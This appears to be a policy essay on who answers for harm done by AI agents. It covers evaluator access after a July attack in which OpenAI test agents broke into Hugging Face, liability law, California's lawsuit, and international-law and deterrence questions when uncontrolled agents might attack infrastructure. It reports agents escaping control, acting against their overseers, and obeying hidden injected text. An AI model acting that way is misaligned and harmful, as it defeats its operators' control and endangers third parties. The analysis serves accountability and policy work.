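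METR got some of this at OpenAI in August, but it couldn't run the main model, and the agreed questions didn't include why the behaviour arose. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing a narrower one first. METR's president, Chris Painter, later gave the US Senate written testimony on the July attack and how to anticipate others. METR published the testimony on 30 September.

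Evaluators who already work inside a laboratory could start much sooner. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. It compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. If an embedded evaluator had been reading OpenAI's internal alerts on 27 June, they might have questioned the decision to let the evaluation continue.

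Critics of these arrangements object that the company under investigation still sets the terms. It can narrow the questions, hold back a model and remove passages from the report. It also decides whether to invite the same people back, which gives them a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks them to be. The critics point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence. Manufacturers lend it engineers who know the aircraft, but the board writes the findings. Courts can't use its report as evidence in a claim for damages, so it can investigate the cause without deciding who pays.

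Access required by law would remove most of the company's control, but it would take time to set up and might exclude people who know the systems well. It would also spread sensitive material more widely. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation holding complete transcripts and training data from several laboratories would be a more attractive target.

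Voluntary access is still worth having, because it produced most of what outsiders know about the July attack. Its results deserve less trust on questions the company excluded. A report based on such access should list the requests the company refused, as METR's report did with the model METR couldn't run.

Legal powers don't guarantee quick answers either. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state says it received mostly blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

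### Claims for damages when the cause can't be shown

Someone who claims damages normally has to prove that the defendant caused the harm, which is difficult if the defendant holds the logs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps some victims. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a company can be liable for a defective agent even if it wasn't careless. Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

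Suppose that one of the records Dana's agent deleted was a request for an urgent heating repair, and that the tenant who sent it became seriously ill. The tenant has no logs. A claim under the new rules would go like this:

1. The tenant shows enough to make the claim plausible, such as the repair request, the date of the deletion and a doctor's report.
2. The court orders the company that made the agent's software to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
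3. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
5. If the tenant has the evidence but the case is still too technically complex to prove, the tenant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.
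6. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that Dana ordered the deletion.

The fifth step may not require the court to choose between explanations. Using the earlier probabilities, there is a 70% chance that the agent acted alone or obeyed hidden text in a letter. Both could be defects in the software, so the court could find a defect likely without deciding which one. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability also doesn't shrink because a third party contributed to the harm, so a hijacker's involvement wouldn't excuse the manufacturer of software that was too easy to hijack.

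Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover damage to property or data used for work. The tenant could therefore sue over the illness, but neither the host nor the property company could use the directive to recover the cost of the lost database. They would have to rely on their contracts or prove that someone was at fault. The Commission proposed another directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

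Where a contract exists, it may be the easiest basis for a legal claim. Lowenstein, a US law firm, suggested in an August note to clients that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate claim when an agent misbehaves there. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, GitHub confirmed that the agent's activity had violated its terms. The platform has to show which account broke the rules, but usually not what the account's owner intended.

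US courts have a rule for harm that only one of several careless people can have caused. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail in California fired towards a third, Charles Summers, and pellets hit him in the eye and the lip. Both had used the same size of shot, so nobody could tell whose gun had injured him. The California Supreme Court held that each hunter had to prove that he wasn't responsible. If neither could, both were liable for the whole injury. The court thought it unfair to leave Summers with nothing when both men had been negligent and had together created the uncertainty about who hit him.

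This reasoning would fit a case in which two companies ran badly controlled agents on the same database and both agents tried to empty it within the same second. The host couldn't prove which command arrived first, but both companies had been careless towards the host.

The rule fits Dana's case much less well because it assumes that every defendant acted wrongfully towards the victim and that one of them caused the harm. If a thief used a copied key, the thief is not among the defendants, and Dana may have done nothing wrong. Shifting the burden of proof would then make an innocent person prove that they did not cause the harm. The host could still argue that the property company was careless with the key and the agent's maker with the software, but would first have to show this.

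### California's suit and the bills in Congress

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack. By then nobody disputed whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the reasons for their behaviour were still only partly known. The state's case doesn't depend on those reasons, because it holds the developer responsible for deciding to run the test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

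The state relies on two laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures. The other covers public nuisance, which is interference with rights shared by a whole community. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

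California is asking for court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of money or property improperly obtained, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

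OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Similar incidents elsewhere don't settle whether OpenAI was careless, and they may help the state, since a widely known risk is easier to foresee. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

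The complaint also names "Does 1–100" as defendants. California allows plaintiffs to sue people whose names they don't yet know and add the names later. A victim can start a case while attribution is open and use the court's powers to get an account holder's name from a provider. This is one of the few legal tools designed for an unknown opponent, but it doesn't help if the provider has already deleted its records.

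*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three main proposals in Congress for national AI rules, none of them law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

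### Naming a responsible party in advance

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would set, before any incident, who pays for one kind of harm. Lawmakers could go further and make every deployer liable for any harm done under its agent's identity. The victim would know whom to call and whom to sue, and wouldn't have to prove whether the agent misread its task or someone hijacked it. The deployer chose to use the agent, profits from it, and is better placed than the victim to limit its permissions and keep its logs.

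Such a rule would also encourage prevention. Suppose a deployer has a 2% chance each year of a stolen key causing $1 million of damage, and storing the key in secure hardware for $5,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. The hardware would prevent $15,000 of expected damage a year. A deployer that has to pay for the damage therefore has a good reason to buy it, which it wouldn't have if it could avoid paying by blaming the thief.

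The argument fails if somebody merely copied the agent's name. The deployer couldn't have prevented that, so making it pay wouldn't reduce harm. It would also reward impostors, since a rival could cause damage in the deployer's name and leave the deployer to pay for it. The visitors who tried stolen passwords on a marketplace in October used the name of a well-known consumer agent, and it would make no sense to charge that agent's maker for the damage.

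A stolen key falls between these cases because the deployer is a victim of the thief but may have left the key in an unprotected file. One way to divide such losses is the US rule for credit cards, which limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised charges to $50, so the bank has to absorb most of the fraud or pass it on to merchants. This works partly because banks can spread the cost over millions of customers. A small property company cannot, so it would need insurance or a shared compensation fund.

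The fairest arrangement is probably to name in advance who must respond to an incident, and to decide separately who pays for the harm. The deployer would have to respond to reports, preserve its logs and help contain the agent, even if it suspected that an impostor was responsible. These duties would be a small burden on a company that turned out not to be involved. The law could presume that the deployer was liable for payment when a request carried a valid signature or key, unless the deployer showed that its agent took no part and that it had protected the key properly. A copied name alone would not be enough to presume liability.

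An innocent deployer would still need evidence to clear itself. Lowenstein advises companies to pick one important agent workflow and check whether their records show what instructions the agent received, which credentials it used and whom it contacted, and then check which of those records would still exist 90 days later. Dana's employer might fail that test simply because it is small. A rule that presumes responsibility should therefore oblige the host and the model provider to hand over records that might help the deployer. A provider log showing that the agent made no model calls between 2:00 and 2:20 that morning would be strong evidence that somebody else had used the key, and the property company has no other way to get that evidence.

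## When the attacker may be a foreign state or an agent no one controls

A court can make a company hand over its logs, but it is much less likely to get records from a foreign government. If a cyberattack kills people and another state may be responsible, ministers rather than courts decide how to respond, and they can retaliate with sanctions or armed force. They may also have to consider whether the attacker is instead an AI agent that no one controls.

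### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed this decision in a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAND ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president through the National Security Council. Seven participants were current or former top officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

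In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and control systems for water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports described similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The participants considered military action against suspected states, and shutting down digital systems to limit the damage. Their preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

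| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI agent no one controls | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

Participants thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also pushed them towards aggressive and preventive action. That is dangerous while attribution is unresolved, because fear of another attack may be strongest while there is still little evidence about the first.

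They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking control of factories, and nobody knew their goals. All four groups now considered cooperation with China vital. They also wanted to attack the agents. Their options ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, but they didn't know which would work. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the ordinary telephone and internet links that any joint response would need.

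Participants wanted a way to quickly trace an agent's owner and tell an accident from an attack, perhaps with help from AI laboratories, where most of the expertise is. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, a detailed response plan, and a private line to China that the two governments would set up and use before any crisis. Smith and colleagues present these as possible investments and don't claim the list is complete.

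The exercise is better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what they would do. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials, and the report doesn't include the number of people who favoured each option. The organisers also gave participants the correct attribution after a week, so the results can't show how they would have behaved if attribution had taken months or if the first confident answer had been wrong. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could let participants attribute the attack quickly.

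*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals carried out cyberattacks with a fictional AI model that the state had backed. Because the scenario made criminals responsible, the officials did not risk retaliating against an innocent state. They still spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of its model. They also discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Sharing widely could expose what a government knows, but Hugging Face and OpenAI found the source of the July attack by comparing records.

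### Retaliating against the wrong state

International law treats a government's possible responses differently, and the main difference is whether the government has to be right about the attacker:

| Response | Does the government need to know who attacked? | If it blames the wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats | No | Still lawful, though it may damage relations |
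| Countermeasures | Yes, and the attacker must be a state | Unlawful |
| Armed self-defence | Yes, and lawyers disagree about attackers that aren't states | Probably unlawful |
| Necessity | No | Can still be lawful if the danger was real and the other conditions were met |

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, such as freezing assets that a treaty protects. An injured state may take one to make the other state stop its unlawful conduct or repair the harm. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its articles on state responsibility. Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong. According to the commission's commentary, a state that relies on its own assessment "acts at its peril", so an honest mistake does not excuse it. If a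 government takes countermeasures whenever it is 80% sure, and its estimates are accurate, it will break the law about one time in five.

Countermeasures resemble provisional containment in that they must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. They must also be proportionate and can't involve force. The injured state first has to demand that the other state comply with its obligations, and offer to negotiate. But a state can't lawfully take countermeasures against a state it only suspects, whereas a company can contain an agent before knowing whether it caused the harm.

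In *The Plea of Necessity*, Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) expect states to answer most hostile cyber operations with unfriendly but lawful acts. After Russia interfered in the 2016 US election, for example, the Obama administration expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions. A government that is unsure who attacked it should probably start with such acts, because they would be lawful even if it blamed the wrong state. But these acts would not stop an agent that no state controls.

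Self-defence requires an armed attack, and how much damage a cyber operation must do to count as one is unclear. The deaths in RAND's scenario would strengthen a claim of self-defence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many states accepted that they could defend themselves against groups such as al-Qaeda, but the International Court of Justice has seemed uncomfortable with allowing self-defence against attacks that have no clear link to a state. Allowing it against an agent with no one behind it would extend the law further. When Arimatsu and Schmitt wrote, no state had relied on self-defence to justify its response to a cyber operation.

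### Acting when the author is unknown

In 1967 the oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. After other attempts to contain the oil had failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn what was left on board. No government protested. Lawyers often cite the bombing as an example of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to avert a grave danger. Necessity doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong, so it can apply to a shipwreck or an earthquake. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, an entry in an online handbook of cyber law, says that when the danger comes from people or groups outside government, the responding state doesn't have to attribute their conduct to another state.

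Suppose that agents running on rented servers in Country B are interfering with water treatment in Country A. Nobody knows who launched them. Country A wants to disable the servers remotely, which might violate B's sovereignty. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles, as *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* explains them, A would have to satisfy five conditions:

1. The threatened interest is essential. Safe drinking water almost certainly qualifies.
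2. The danger is grave and imminent. A few false sensor readings probably wouldn't be enough, but poisoned water about to reach homes would.
3. Disabling the servers is the only way to prevent the harm. If A could run the plants by hand for a week, it would have to do that, even at a much higher cost.
4. The act doesn't seriously damage an essential interest of another state. It might fail this test if the same servers also ran B's hospitals.
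5. A didn't contribute substantially to the danger. If the agents had escaped from a laboratory that A's government had been supposed to supervise, B could argue that A had lost the right to plead necessity.

Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide by international lawyers on how existing law applies to cyber operations, states the first three conditions in Rule 26 and mentions the other two only in its commentary. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, finds little evidence that states regard the fourth condition as binding. In several of the old cases behind the doctrine, nobody weighed one state's interests against another's. Without the fourth condition, A could claim that its water supply justified shutting down B's hospitals.

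Lawyers also disagree about whether necessity can justify force. The Tallinn manual leaves this open, while the essay argues that it can't, because the ban on force is a rule from which states may not depart. More generally, Arimatsu and Schmitt think necessity is often a more defensible basis for responding to serious cyber operations than countermeasures or self-defence. But the essay warns that states could use necessity as a pretext, since it lets them interfere with a country that has done nothing wrong. The essay found no case in which a state had invoked it over a cyber incident, so the limits of necessity are largely untested.

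Necessity therefore suits a narrow defensive act, such as disabling a particular server, but can't justify punishing anyone. Under the commission's commentary, A would be responsible if the danger turned out not to exist, as it would be for a mistake about any other such justification. A would therefore need to be more certain about the danger to its water than about who was behind it.

### A state's duty to stop harm from its territory

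Country A may be able to hold B responsible for something easier to prove than the attack itself. In the Corfu Channel case, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and hadn't warned the ships.

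The Tallinn manual applies the same idea, known as due diligence, to cyber operations. A state that knows someone is using computers on its territory to do serious harm to another state must take feasible steps to stop it. For the water attack, this would work as follows:

1. A sends B the server addresses, the times of the attacks and evidence of the damage. B can no longer say it didn't know.
2. B takes whatever steps it reasonably can, such as ordering the hosting company to disconnect the servers.
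3. If B could act but refuses, it has broken its own duty. A may then take countermeasures over that failure, without proving who launched the agents.

This approach has limits. Some governments, including those of the United States and Israel, doubt that due diligence in cyberspace is yet a binding rule. Even if it is, B only has to make a reasonable effort, so if the agents copy themselves to a third country before B disconnects them, B has done its duty even though the attacks continue. If B does fail to act, A's countermeasures would have to be proportionate to that failure, which may be much less serious than the attack.

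Even so, A should nearly always notify B. If B disconnects the servers, the harm may stop. If B refuses, A has a stronger case that its only remaining option is to disable them.

### How a suspect state gives cover to others

Governments also retaliate to discourage the next attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of deterrence when the defender can't be sure whom to punish. In the model, one defender faces several possible attackers. The defender sees a clue, uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each suspect is to be guilty, and retaliates against any suspect whose probability of guilt is high enough. The clue can be a false alarm or point to the wrong attacker, and the defender can also miss an attack altogether.

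If the cost of suffering retaliation is set at 1, attacker *i* attacks when its benefit is greater than

the sum, over all clues, of [P(clue | i attacks) − P(clue | no attack)] × P(retaliation against i | clue).

The model takes a state's chance of suffering retaliation if it attacks and subtracts its chance if it does not, because a state may suffer retaliation by mistake even if it does nothing. The difference is how much an attack raises the attacker's chance of suffering retaliation.

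Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clue is twice as likely to appear when State B attacks as when State A does. If both attack equally often, the clue means there is a 67% chance that B is guilty. A defender that retaliates when it is at least 60% sure will strike B. But if A starts attacking four times as often as B, the same clue means there is a 67% chance that A is guilty and a 33% chance that B is. B can now attack and leave the same clue without facing retaliation.

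An aggressive state therefore draws suspicion away from the others, so every attacker in the model attacks more often. The increase is limited because suspicion depends mainly on how states compare. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would look at least as suspicious as before.

Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government that focuses on one or two main adversaries can encourage the others to attack. They also find that false-flag attackers do best by imitating states that are aggressive and easy to identify, because the defender will readily believe the planted evidence.

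### When better detection weakens deterrence

In the model, better evidence can lead to more attacks. In one example, the United States is watching for attacks by North Korea. A connection from a North Korean server appears in three-quarters of attacks, and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The United States retaliates only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that North Korea attacked. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, North Korea attacks 25% of the time and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of these connections.

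Then American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. Finding the code makes them certain that North Korea attacked, but a North Korean connection without the code gives them more reason than before to suspect a false alarm. If North Korea still attacked 25% of the time, the probability of an attack after such a connection would fall from 50% to 40%, and the United States would stop retaliating in those cases. North Korea can therefore attack more often, and in the new equilibrium it does so 33% of the time.

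Another example concerns Iran, which suspects both Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. One kind of clue points mainly to Israel, and another can come only from Saudi Arabia. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi:

1. The Saudi-looking clue used to prove Saudi guilt. It now means only a 38% chance of it, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia.
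2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks whenever it can.
3. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi. The probability that Israel is responsible for one falls from 76% to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel too.
4. Both countries now attack at every opportunity.

These examples don't show that governments should avoid gathering evidence. In the model, reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence, and neither does detecting more attacks when the defender can identify their source correctly. Deterrence can weaken when the defender detects more attacks but can't tell who launched them, or when it waits for certainty where it used to act on weaker evidence.

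A defender can also strengthen deterrence by committing in advance to a retaliation policy. The best policy is tougher after some clues but may be more lenient after very ambiguous ones.

Following the model can lead a government to break the law. Retaliating when it is 60% confident of who attacked may deter attackers well, but any countermeasures it takes against the wrong state are unlawful. It can reduce this risk by responding to weaker evidence with unfriendly but lawful acts and keeping countermeasures for cases it can prove.

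### An attacker that retaliation can't deter

Baliga and colleagues assume that every attacker would rather avoid retaliation. An agent that no one controls has no territory, trade or diplomats to lose, so in their model it would attack whenever it had anything to gain, however strong the evidence against it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling that it can retaliate, but the signal would give this agent no reason to hold back.

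Uncontrolled agents could also make states harder to deter. In the earlier example, a clue gave a 67% chance that State B was guilty when A and B attacked equally often. If uncontrolled agents attack twice as often as either state and, when they attack, are as likely as A to leave this clue, that chance falls to 40% and the defender no longer retaliates. B could also release an agent deliberately and claim that it had escaped. Baliga and colleagues don't discuss AI agents, but their result covers any attacker that becomes more aggressive.

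Evidence that distinguishes attacks by uncontrolled agents from attacks by states would therefore become more valuable. If provider logs or replays could show that an attack came from an uncontrolled agent, states would find it harder to blame such agents for their own attacks. Stronger defences would also help, because they reduce what an attacker can gain whether or not it fears punishment.

Most agents also have people behind them who can be deterred. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, an average of nearly 90 each. Penalties could make those people more careful before an agent escapes, but wouldn't stop an agent that already has.

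An agent that doesn't fear retaliation may still respond to other things. In Anthropic's replays, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed a note prohibiting access. RAND's participants wanted to understand the agents' motives because they couldn't tell whether there was anything to communicate or negotiate. A polite notice can't be relied on to stop a hostile agent, but testing one takes very little effort.

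### The incident channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up something like the private line that RAND's participants had wanted. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements both governments issued after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, and the Chinese government said it would be in November.

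Each statement devotes one sentence to the channel. Neither defines an incident, specifies who will answer, sets a time for replying, or requires a government to report anything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was expected to lead the American side of the talks, but that doesn't settle who would answer a call in the middle of the night about an attack on a power station.

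The channel could also disappear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the two governments held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but that it did not continue after the US administration changed.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns of a danger similar to the one in RAND's exercise, that rival powers could mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation. An expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina thinks sweeping cooperation is unrealistic and recommends narrower steps, including joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. A joint exercise could show both governments where their procedures fail before a real incident occurs.

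Through a working channel, one government could tell the other about harmful servers on its territory, which would trigger the other's duty to stop the harm. It could also make the demand that has to come before countermeasures, or find out whether the other country was under attack too. A bare denial or a claim that an agent had escaped would be weak evidence, since a guilty government could say the same thing as an innocent one. Server addresses and logs would be stronger evidence, because the government receiving them could compare them with its own records.
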